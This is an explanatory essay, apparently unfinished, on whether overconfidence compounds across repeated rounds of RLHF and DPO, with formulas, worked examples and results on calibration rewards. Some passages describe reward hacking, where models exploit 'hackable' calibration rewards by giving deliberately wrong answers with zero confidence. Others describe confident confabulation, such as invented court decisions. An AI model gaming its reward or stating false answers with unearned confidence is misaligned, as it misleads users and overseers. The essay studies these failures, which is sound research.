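# Compounding miscalibration across successive rounds of RLHF

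## Rounds of preference training and the meaning of miscalibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers often repeat the process, collecting new judgements on the newest model's answers and training again. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In the position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that this kind of training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. The effect of further rounds is less clear. Each round might make the model more confident in answers it has made up, or the harm might occur once and stay the same, level off, or shrink as people rate the errors lower.

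### One round, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing tokens one at a time. A model trained only on web text will continue a question as readily as answer it, so developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts for this. SFT prepares the model for the repeated rounds of preference training that follow.

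The model in training, known as the policy, writes two or more answers to each prompt, and raters choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

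$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

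Finally the policy learns to write answers that score well, usually through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, in InstructGPT's case the SFT model. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from.

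Truth appears nowhere in these formulas. A false answer loses reward only to the extent that raters noticed such answers and marked them down.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter way to the same objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

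An answer that scores $\beta$ points above a rival thus sees its odds against that rival rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, relative to the reference. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. The awkward normalising term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on the preference pairs directly:

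$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO does not need a separate reward model.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) under that name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is right. It involves no preferences, so it does not count as preference training here.

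A round is one full cycle of sampling answers from the current model, collecting new preferences on them, and training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle "can be iterated continuously", though most of their comparisons came from SFT models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds. In each round, they trained the reward model for five epochs (passes over the same data) and the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. More epochs or steps don't add rounds, because they bring in no new preferences. A stage is a part of the pipeline with its own method, such as SFT, preference training or RLVR, and it can contain one round, several, or none. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that leading models go through "many iterative rounds of training", but he means post-training in general, not only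 preference training.

### What one round leaves for the next

Miscalibration can compound only if rounds influence each other. They can do so in five ways, most of which developers can enable or prevent.

The policy's weights are the most obvious thing that carries over between rounds. A round that starts from the last round's policy inherits all its behaviors, and Wolf and colleagues warn that some bad ones may be hard to unlearn. As alternatives, they describe starting each round from the SFT model or from a blend of older and newer weights.

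The KL penalty increases as the policy diverges from the reference model, so the choice of reference affects how much drift can accumulate across rounds. If the reference remains the SFT model throughout, the penalty covers all drift since SFT. If developers replace the reference with the latest policy at each round, the penalty restarts from zero, and the policy can drift further in each round without being penalized for earlier drift.

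In the scheme of Wolf and colleagues, the policy from the previous round writes both answers in every new pair that raters see. If that policy has stopped hedging, raters have no hedged answer to choose, and the new comparisons provide no evidence that hedging was better. If both answers are confident inventions, raters still mark one as preferred.

The reward model can also carry old judgements forward, for instance when developers average it with earlier versions. Some pipelines replace the human rater with an AI judge, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such feedback may inherit the judge's biases. A fixed judge would bias training in the same direction every round, while a judge built from the policy could drift with it, which seems more worrying.

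Last, old preference data often stays in use. In the iterative DPO recipe of *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the dataset starts empty and grows with each iteration. Keeping old pairs could worsen miscalibration or limit it, because they preserve any preference early raters had for confident wording, but also examples of hedged answers that later policies no longer produce.

Restarting from SFT with an SFT reference closes only the routes through weights and reference. The previous policy still wrote the answers.

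### Calibration and confident confabulation

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

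The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a percentage with each.

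| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18. Now suppose that after another round of training the model gives the same ten answers, six of them right as before, but claims 95% for every one. There is a single group with a gap of 0.35, so ECE has nearly doubled while accuracy has not moved. (ECE also depends on how one draws the groups, which makes comparisons between rounds awkward.)

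The example treated confidence as a stated percentage, but confidence has at least four signs. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) surveys methods based on each.

Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that long answers do not get lower scores just because they are long. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.71.

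Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated samples requires no access to the model's internals. If seven of ten attempts at a question name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. For longer answers, one has to group the attempts by meaning.

A stated percentage is the easiest measure of confidence to collect, but it may carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply prompted for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right. A measure of spread in the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

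Most users judge a model's confidence by its wording, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "it is well known that". To use these phrases in a formula, someone must first map them to numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that verbal confidence, whether in words or numbers, may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

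Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signs can disagree within one model. This matters for repeated training because raters see text, not token probabilities, and can reward an assured tone. Over several rounds, wording could therefore shift while the probabilities hardly move, or the two could move at different speeds. A finding about one sign can't be applied to another without measuring that one separately.

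A confident confabulation is a false answer that the model makes up and gives with high confidence, as measured by one of these signs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention legal questions, where leading models invented court decisions in evaluations and presented them with complete assurance. If the model had added "I may be misremembering this" to the same invented case, the answer would be just as false, but the reader would have a reason to check it. That would be a low-confidence error, and a calibrated model should make some of those. In the ten-question example, the same four answers are wrong before and after the extra round, but the model claims 95% confidence in only one of them before it and in all four after it. If those answers are inventions and high confidence means, say, 90% or more, the model has gone from one confident confabulation to four without inventing anything new.

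The reverse can also happen. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A model can make things up less often and still sound more confident when it does. A model that confidently repeats a popular misconception isn't confabulating, since it has invented nothing, but both kinds of error affect ECE in the same way.

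### Five ways the error could develop

The evidence has to separate five hypotheses. The figures below are invented to show how ECE might change over four rounds under each one. All five start at the same value and change by the same amount in the first step.

| Hypothesis | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off shift | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
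| Constant additions | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Growing additions | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Additions that die out | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Correction by fresh feedback | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Measuring a model before and after a single round of preference training fills in the first two columns, where all the rows are identical.

Each hypothesis has a plausible mechanism. A one-off shift would make sense if the chat format caused most of the miscalibration, since a model learns the format only once. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding consistent with this: instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer coming from the user. Each round would add a constant amount of miscalibration if raters always rewarded confident-sounding answers by the same amount,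 and if each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference.

For each round to add more miscalibration than the last, earlier rounds must make the input to later ones worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe such a loop for synthetic training data, where a miscalibrated model produces confident errors that are then used in the next round of training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found overconfidence more pronounced by the fifth round of a self-improvement procedure. That procedure was not RLHF, and the finding fits constant additions per round about as well as growing ones.

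The miscalibration added in each round could shrink to nothing because training penalizes each further move away from a fixed reference model more heavily. It could also shrink because confidence cannot exceed 100%. A model that already claims near-certainty about almost everything can barely raise its stated confidence, so a flat line may only mean that the measure has hit its ceiling.

The argument that further rounds of RLHF correct miscalibration rests on how reward models fail. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, explain that a reward model learns from the early policy's mostly low-scoring answers and then misjudges the higher-scoring ones that training produces. In another round, raters judge those newer answers and the reward model is refitted to their choices. This corrects miscalibration between reward scores and human preferences, but a reward model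 could predict its raters perfectly and still give a high score to a fluent fabrication that none of them checked. Fresh feedback should reduce a policy's overconfidence only where raters catch the false answers, or at least stop favouring the confident ones.

A rise in expected calibration error (ECE) across rounds would not by itself show that miscalibration compounds. Compounding means that miscalibration grows because of what earlier rounds left in the model or the data, but ECE could also rise because four rounds contain four times as much optimisation as one. If a single round of the same total length, with no new answers or preferences, raised ECE by as much, repetition would not have contributed to the increase.

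## What theory predicts over repeated rounds

The training objective of a single round has an exact solution, so applying that solution repeatedly shows what several rounds do. The result depends mostly on which model serves as the reference and what the reward favours. If the reward slightly favours sounding sure, one common setup makes the model more assertive every round, while another does so only in the first.

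### Iterating the optimum

DPO starts from this solution, $\pi^*$, which is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives it by combining the reward and the penalty into a single KL term plus a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x) $$

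The constant does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

Call the SFT model $\pi_0$ and the reward in round $k$ $r_k$. If the reference in each round is the policy from the last one, the factors pile up:

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\,e^{r_k/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_k)/\beta}$$

If the reference is always the SFT model, only the newest reward counts:

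$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{r_k/\beta}$$

In that case earlier rounds have no effect on the optimum, except through whatever they did to $r_k$.

This is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Even odds are 0, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that make the same claim, one as a flat assertion and one with a hedge. In every round, the log-odds of the assertion equal the reference model's log-odds plus the assertion's reward minus the hedged answer's, with that difference divided by $\beta$.

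Suppose the two start at even odds, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the assertion earns a confidence premium of 0.05, meaning extra reward for sounding sure with correctness held fixed. (Whether raters actually reward confidence this way is an empirical question, and this calculation only assumes a size for the premium.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then pick the assertion 51.2% of the time, a bias too small to notice by reading the comparisons. Each round adds 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 to the reference's log-odds in favor of the assertion.

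| Share of assertions (%) | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy as reference | 50 | 62 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| SFT model as reference | 50 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Latest policy as reference, premium halves each round | 50 | 62 | 68 | 71 | 72 | 72 |

In the last row the additions are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 1, so the share levels off at 73%.

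If the reference is reset to the latest policy before each round and the reward stays fixed, five rounds at $\beta$ = 0.1 end at exactly the same policy as one round at $\beta$ = 0.02. In this simple case, repeating rounds weakens the KL penalty even though $\beta$ stays the same. A single round at $\beta$ = 0.1 doesn't have this effect, because it stops at 62% no matter how many steps it runs.

The first row also shows why percentages are a poor scale for this question. The log-odds rise by 0.5 every round, but the share of assertions rises by 12 points, then 11, 9, 6 and 4. Calibration error flattens in the same way. Suppose readers take an assertion to mean 95% and a hedge to mean 70%, and the claims are right 70% of the time in either wording. The hedged answers are then perfectly calibrated and the assertions are off by 25 points, so ECE is 0.25 times the share of assertions. It rises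 from 0.125 to 0.23 over the five rounds, in smaller steps each time, although the pressure toward assertion stays constant.

Developers can also choose a reference between the two kinds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) cites published methods that refresh the reference during training or set it to a moving average of past policies. It also cites Hugging Face's widely used training library, which supports such schemes. If the reference is a blend that gives weight $\lambda$ to the latest policy's log-probabilities and $1-\lambda$ to the SFT model's, the total shift approaches $0.5/(1-\lambda)$. An even blend therefore has a ceiling of 73%. At $\lambda$ = 0.9 the ceiling is above 99%, too high to be much of a limit. The even blend produces exactly the numbers in the table's last row, so an observer can't tell from a curve of that shape whether the premium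 is fading or the reference is limiting the policy's shift.

Repeated rounds amplify whatever the reward favours on balance, so they can make assertions less common as well as more common. If raters catch enough false assertions on some kind of question to lower the reward for asserting by 0.10, the net premium there is −0.05, and with a moving reference, the share of assertions falls from 50% to 8% in five rounds.

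### Whether the premium lasts

A constant premium is a strong assumption, because raters can only judge hedging in pairs where one answer hedges and the other doesn't. If the policy asserts with probability $p$, the share of such pairs is $2p(1-p)$. That share is 50% at the start of the example, 30% after three rounds and 14% after five. It falls to 2% when the policy asserts 99% of the time.

Fewer informative pairs make the premium harder to estimate. With $n$ informative pairs split nearly evenly, the standard error of the estimated premium is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Out of 10,000 comparisons, 5,000 are informative at the start, which gives a standard error of 0.028. After five rounds, only 1,400 are informative and the standard error is 0.053, as large as the premium. Such data provide little evidence for a reward model fitted from scratch to distinguish the two tones, and regularisation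 will tend to keep the estimated difference near zero. However, the premium can persist if developers reuse the old reward model or the old pairs.

If the reward premium for assertions does vanish, the share of assertions stays where it is under a moving reference, because nothing brings the hedged answers back. Under a fixed SFT reference, the optimal share returns to the SFT model's 50%, so hedged answers reappear in the samples and raters can judge them again.

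There is also an effect in the other direction, which Chen and colleagues study for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO whose reward for an answer is its chance of beating a sampled rival. The choice of sampling can change the IPO optimum when there are three answers, though not when there are only two. Suppose a confident answer beats a hedged one 60% of the time, and the two beat an incoherent third answer 95% and 94% of the time. Because they do almost equally well against the incoherent answer, including it as a rival narrows the gap between their rewards. If raters see all three equally often as rivals, the confident answer's reward is 0.07 higher than the hedged one's. Once the policy has stopped producing the incoherent answer, the difference is 0.10. Chen and colleagues prove a general version: when preferences get stronger with distance along a ranking, sampling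 more from the top widens the gaps between the leading answers, under a condition on the preference probabilities that this example meets. The premium could therefore grow over early rounds, as bad answers disappear, and fade later, as hedged ones do.

They then let the learned policy influence both the sampling and the reference policy in the next round. When updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy, strongly ordered preferences can make the policy collapse onto extreme solutions. Cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can make it oscillate without settling. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, find similar dynamics for DPO, and report experiments on real preference data that are consistent with the analysis. This is close to a theory of compounding, but it concerns concentration on preferred answers. The model doesn't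 include whether answers are true, so it would treat collapse onto correct answers the same as collapse onto incorrect ones.

### When the reward follows the model's own probability

Some pipelines take the reward from the policy itself rather than from an outside source. They have the model score its own answers, or they reward an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's other attempts. The reward then depends on how probable the answer already is under the model.

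The cleanest version pays an answer in proportion to its log-probability under the last policy, $r_k(y)=\alpha\log\pi_{k-1}(y)$. Putting this into the formula with a moving reference gives

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\,e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{k-1}} \;=\; \pi_{k-1}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

so each round multiplies the log-odds by $1+\alpha/\beta$ where a constant premium would add to them. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\beta$ = 0.1 the factor is 1.5. Imagine a model that is unsure whether an obscure painter was born in Lyon or Dijon and splits 60/40. The split becomes 65/35 after one round, then 71/29, 80/20 and 89/11 after the fourth. If the model was calibrated at the start, it is right on 60% of such questions. It would still pick the same town each time and still be right on 60% of them, but its confidence would now be 89%. No one has told it anything about painters.

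Of the mechanisms here, only this one produces additions in log-odds that grow from round to round. It amplifies the model's existing lean, whether towards assertion or hedging, and leaves an exact 50/50 split unchanged.

Real self-judging is unlikely to follow a logarithm exactly. If the reward is 0.1 times the share of other samples that agree, the effect is nearly the same at first, because the reward gap is proportional to the log-odds near an even split. The 60/40 split reaches 87% in four rounds. Later, the amount added to the log-odds each round levels off at a constant, since agreement can't exceed 100%. A strict majority vote that gives a reward of 0.1 to the winner and nothing to the rest adds 1 to the log-odds from the first round, however close the vote, so 60% becomes 80% after one round and 99% after four.

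With a fixed SFT reference, the log-odds in the logarithmic version stay bounded as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$. With the same numbers, the split rises from 60% to 69% and levels off. If $\alpha$ is at least $\beta$, the log-odds grow without limit even though the reference is fixed.

### Does DPO push margins to infinity?

A different argument says that accumulation needs no repeated rounds, because DPO alone drives the model towards certainty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, state it as a theorem about facts that the reference model does not know. Write $\Delta$ for the margin, meaning how far training has moved the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one away from the reference. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope is

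$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the margin always lowers the loss further, and training never finishes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the margin goes to infinity and the model's uncertainty about its first token goes to zero.

The slope is correct, but the loss describes a pair whose label always points the same way. Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first answer and the rest prefer the second. The average loss is then

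$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

with slope $-\beta\,(p-\sigma(\beta\Delta))$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=p$, which means

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

Past that point, the raters who disagree pull the margin back. The optimum is infinite only when nobody disagrees.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always wins, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward to explain it, and the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. They add that small samples can create this situation by chance. An answer that 80% of raters prefer will win all three of three independent votes about half the time. A single vote is always unanimous, and datasets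 often contain only one judgement per pair, so the theorem's condition is more common than it looks.

Their remedy, IPO, replaces the unbounded logit with the preference probability. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise contrasts DPO, which can end in deterministic choices, with IPO, whose squared loss discourages large departures from the reference. For two answers and a penalty of 0.1, the optimal margins are as follows.

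| Raters who prefer the first answer | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Even with a finite margin, an 80/20 split among raters would nearly eliminate the less popular answer at the DPO optimum. A margin of 13.9 multiplies the odds in favor of the more popular answer by about a million.

In practice, training stops long before that. Even when all the labels agree, the slope shrinks as the margin widens, and if gradient descent moved the margin directly, the margin would grow only with the logarithm of training time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ten epochs of DPO raised a related measure, the gap between the top two candidates for the first token, only from 3.61 to 4.51. One of their models, Qwen3-8B, showed no runaway growth.

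Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model may be safer than DPO. Developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite reward needed to fit unanimous labels exactly. This underfitting keeps the policy closer to its reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

The theorem's last step also has a gap. The margin compares only the preferred and rejected answers, but a policy is certain of an answer only when that answer has nearly all the probability. A policy can widen the margin indefinitely by pushing the rejected answer towards zero while the preferred one stays at 10% and other answers share the rest. Concluding that an infinite margin produces a confident confabulation therefore requires assuming that the probability goes to the preferred answer rather than to a third one.

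Over several rounds, DPO adds to the margin only if the developers refresh the reference model. Each round then adds its own $\mathrm{logit}(p)/\beta$, as in the first table.

### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Nothing in the iterated formula requires the reward to favour confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed one that favours accuracy about confidence, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a stated confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A program sets $c$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

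$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. The remaining term, $p^2$, is larger for more likely answers, so the model should also give its best guess. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.36 if the model claims 60% confidence, 0.24 if it claims 95%, and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

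With this reward, a moving reference and $\beta$ = 0.1, the log-odds of claiming 60% over claiming 95% rise by about 1.2 per round, so repetition concentrates the policy on the honest number. A modest confidence premium would not undo this. If raters added $0.05\,q$ to the reward, the optimum would shift from $p$ to $p+0.025$, and further rounds would concentrate probability around that slightly inflated value rather than push it towards 100%.

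The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no lower bound, and adding it to a correctness reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. On a coin-flip question, an honest model's expected reward is 0.5 for correctness plus −0.69 from the logarithmic score, or −0.19 in total. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule, suitably weighted, avoids this problem.

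Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, starting from the version trained only to predict text. One set of runs used 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question, so that low confidence was appropriate for some questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR.

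| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR was about one point less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA, but it removed nearly all of the calibration error. RLVR also lowered ECE there, probably because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. On the other datasets, RLVR barely changed accuracy and made ECE worse. Models trained on mathematics problems followed the same pattern. On mathematics, ECE was 0.26 for RLVR and 0.10 for RLCR, and elsewhere it was 0.49 for RLVR and 0.25 for RLCR.

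RLCR also asks the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number, but this explains only a little of the gain. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instructions, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model without the analysis step reached 0.09. The RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

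RLCR is a variant of RLVR and needs questions with checkable answers. It therefore shows what a reward can achieve in one training run, but not what would happen to calibration if later preference rounds pushed the model toward miscalibration.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generalises the design to any pair of functions, one giving the reward for a right answer at each confidence and the other for a wrong answer. It defines a pair as "non-hackable" if higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one, honest confidence maximises expected reward, and the highest achievable expected reward rises with the chance of being right. RLCR's formula meets these conditions, but only if the Brier term has a weight of 1 or less. At a weight of 2, an answer with a 20% chance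 of being right, given with an honest 20% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues tried hackable rewards but found no clear evidence that models exploited them. Tan and colleagues report that models do exploit them selectively on practical datasets, and that non-hackable rewards are resistant to this. They also place non-hackable rewards on a spectrum. Most of these rewards are highest when the model states its confidence honestly, but they differ in how they penalize errors. At one end, slight overconfidence is penalized less than slight underconfidence, and at the other end the reverse is true. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. The plain correctness reward of RLVR is at the overconfident extreme because it doesn't penalize any stated confidence,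 so a model gets no more reward for bluffing than for honesty, but a model that already bluffs has no incentive to stop.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model says, and that models that have already been post-trained rarely state low confidence. This objection bears directly on repeated rounds. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5. High values dominated for wrong answers too.

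Their first proposition explains why this is hard to undo. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values, and value $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and expected reward $u_i$. The gradient on that value's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the values. If the model says "50%" once in a hundred answers, the push towards saying it is at most a hundredth of the range of rewards, even when 50% is exactly right.

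When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell, but confidence got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model seemed to lower its average confidence by shifting among a few values it used often. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had found that separation improved, and the difference may be because they started from a base model. Wang and colleagues added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, in which they trained the model on examples across the full range of confidence. This improved both calibration and separation for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

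If Wang and colleagues are right, the order of training matters in a way the closed-form solution doesn't capture. At the exact optimum, a reward gap shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether hedges make up half the samples or one in a thousand. But when gradients are estimated from samples, an early round that nearly eliminates hedges makes a later correction much slower. Early miscalibration would then persist even if no later round added to it.

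### Where real training departs from the formulas

The closed form assumes that every round reaches its optimum, but developers usually stop sooner. With a fixed SFT reference, the predicted share of assertions is 62% from the first round on. If each round starts from the last policy's weights but covers only half the remaining distance in log-odds, the share is 56%, 59% and 61% after the first three rounds. The optimum stays the same throughout, but an observer could easily mistake this unfinished optimisation for an effect of repetition.

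Some training runs, including those of Damani and colleagues, have no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer in the first round, so nothing accumulates in later rounds. How assertive such a model becomes depends on when training stops and which answers it happens to sample.

The formulas also assume that the fitted reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. Its errors on confident wording may be larger than the premium raters place on that wording, in either direction, and they change with each round's new comparisons, so the sequence of equal additions is best read as a baseline. The Bradley-Terry model is also a simplification, since it gives every answer a single score and so rules out the preference cycles that can produce oscillation.

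The assumption that matters most for confabulation is probably that the policy can adjust each answer to each prompt independently. In the painter example, if the reward depends only on tone, "Lyon" and "Dijon" get the same reward when stated flatly. The odds between them therefore stay at 60/40 through any number of rounds, and only the hedged versions become less likely. Under this assumption, the theory predicts that the model's wording will become steadily more certain while its repeated samples disagree as much as before. But a neural network uses the same weights for tone, for choosing between towns and for every other prompt, so training that rewards assurance in one place may sharpen probabilities in another. The closed form doesn't give the size of this effect.

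## Whether raters and reward models favour confident answers

The theory assumed that a confident answer gets slightly more reward than a hedged answer making the same claim. Experiments with people and with reward models mostly support this. They provide much less evidence about the size of the difference in reward units, and none of the experiments below measured it again after a round of training had changed the answers.

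### Human raters

The most direct experiment on people is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which used models that are now several generations old. The study first tested which faults lower a rater's overall opinion. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, while another rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them by much less.

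The researchers then varied the model's tone with a hidden instruction to write either assertively, as if it knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since people may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

The error marks are better evidence, and they show that tone affected what crowdworkers believed about the facts. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a subset of the outputs and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer.

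Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims. The error comparison excludes refusals, but the remaining cautious answers may still have been less useful, so some of the apparent dislike of hedging could be a dislike of answers with little content.

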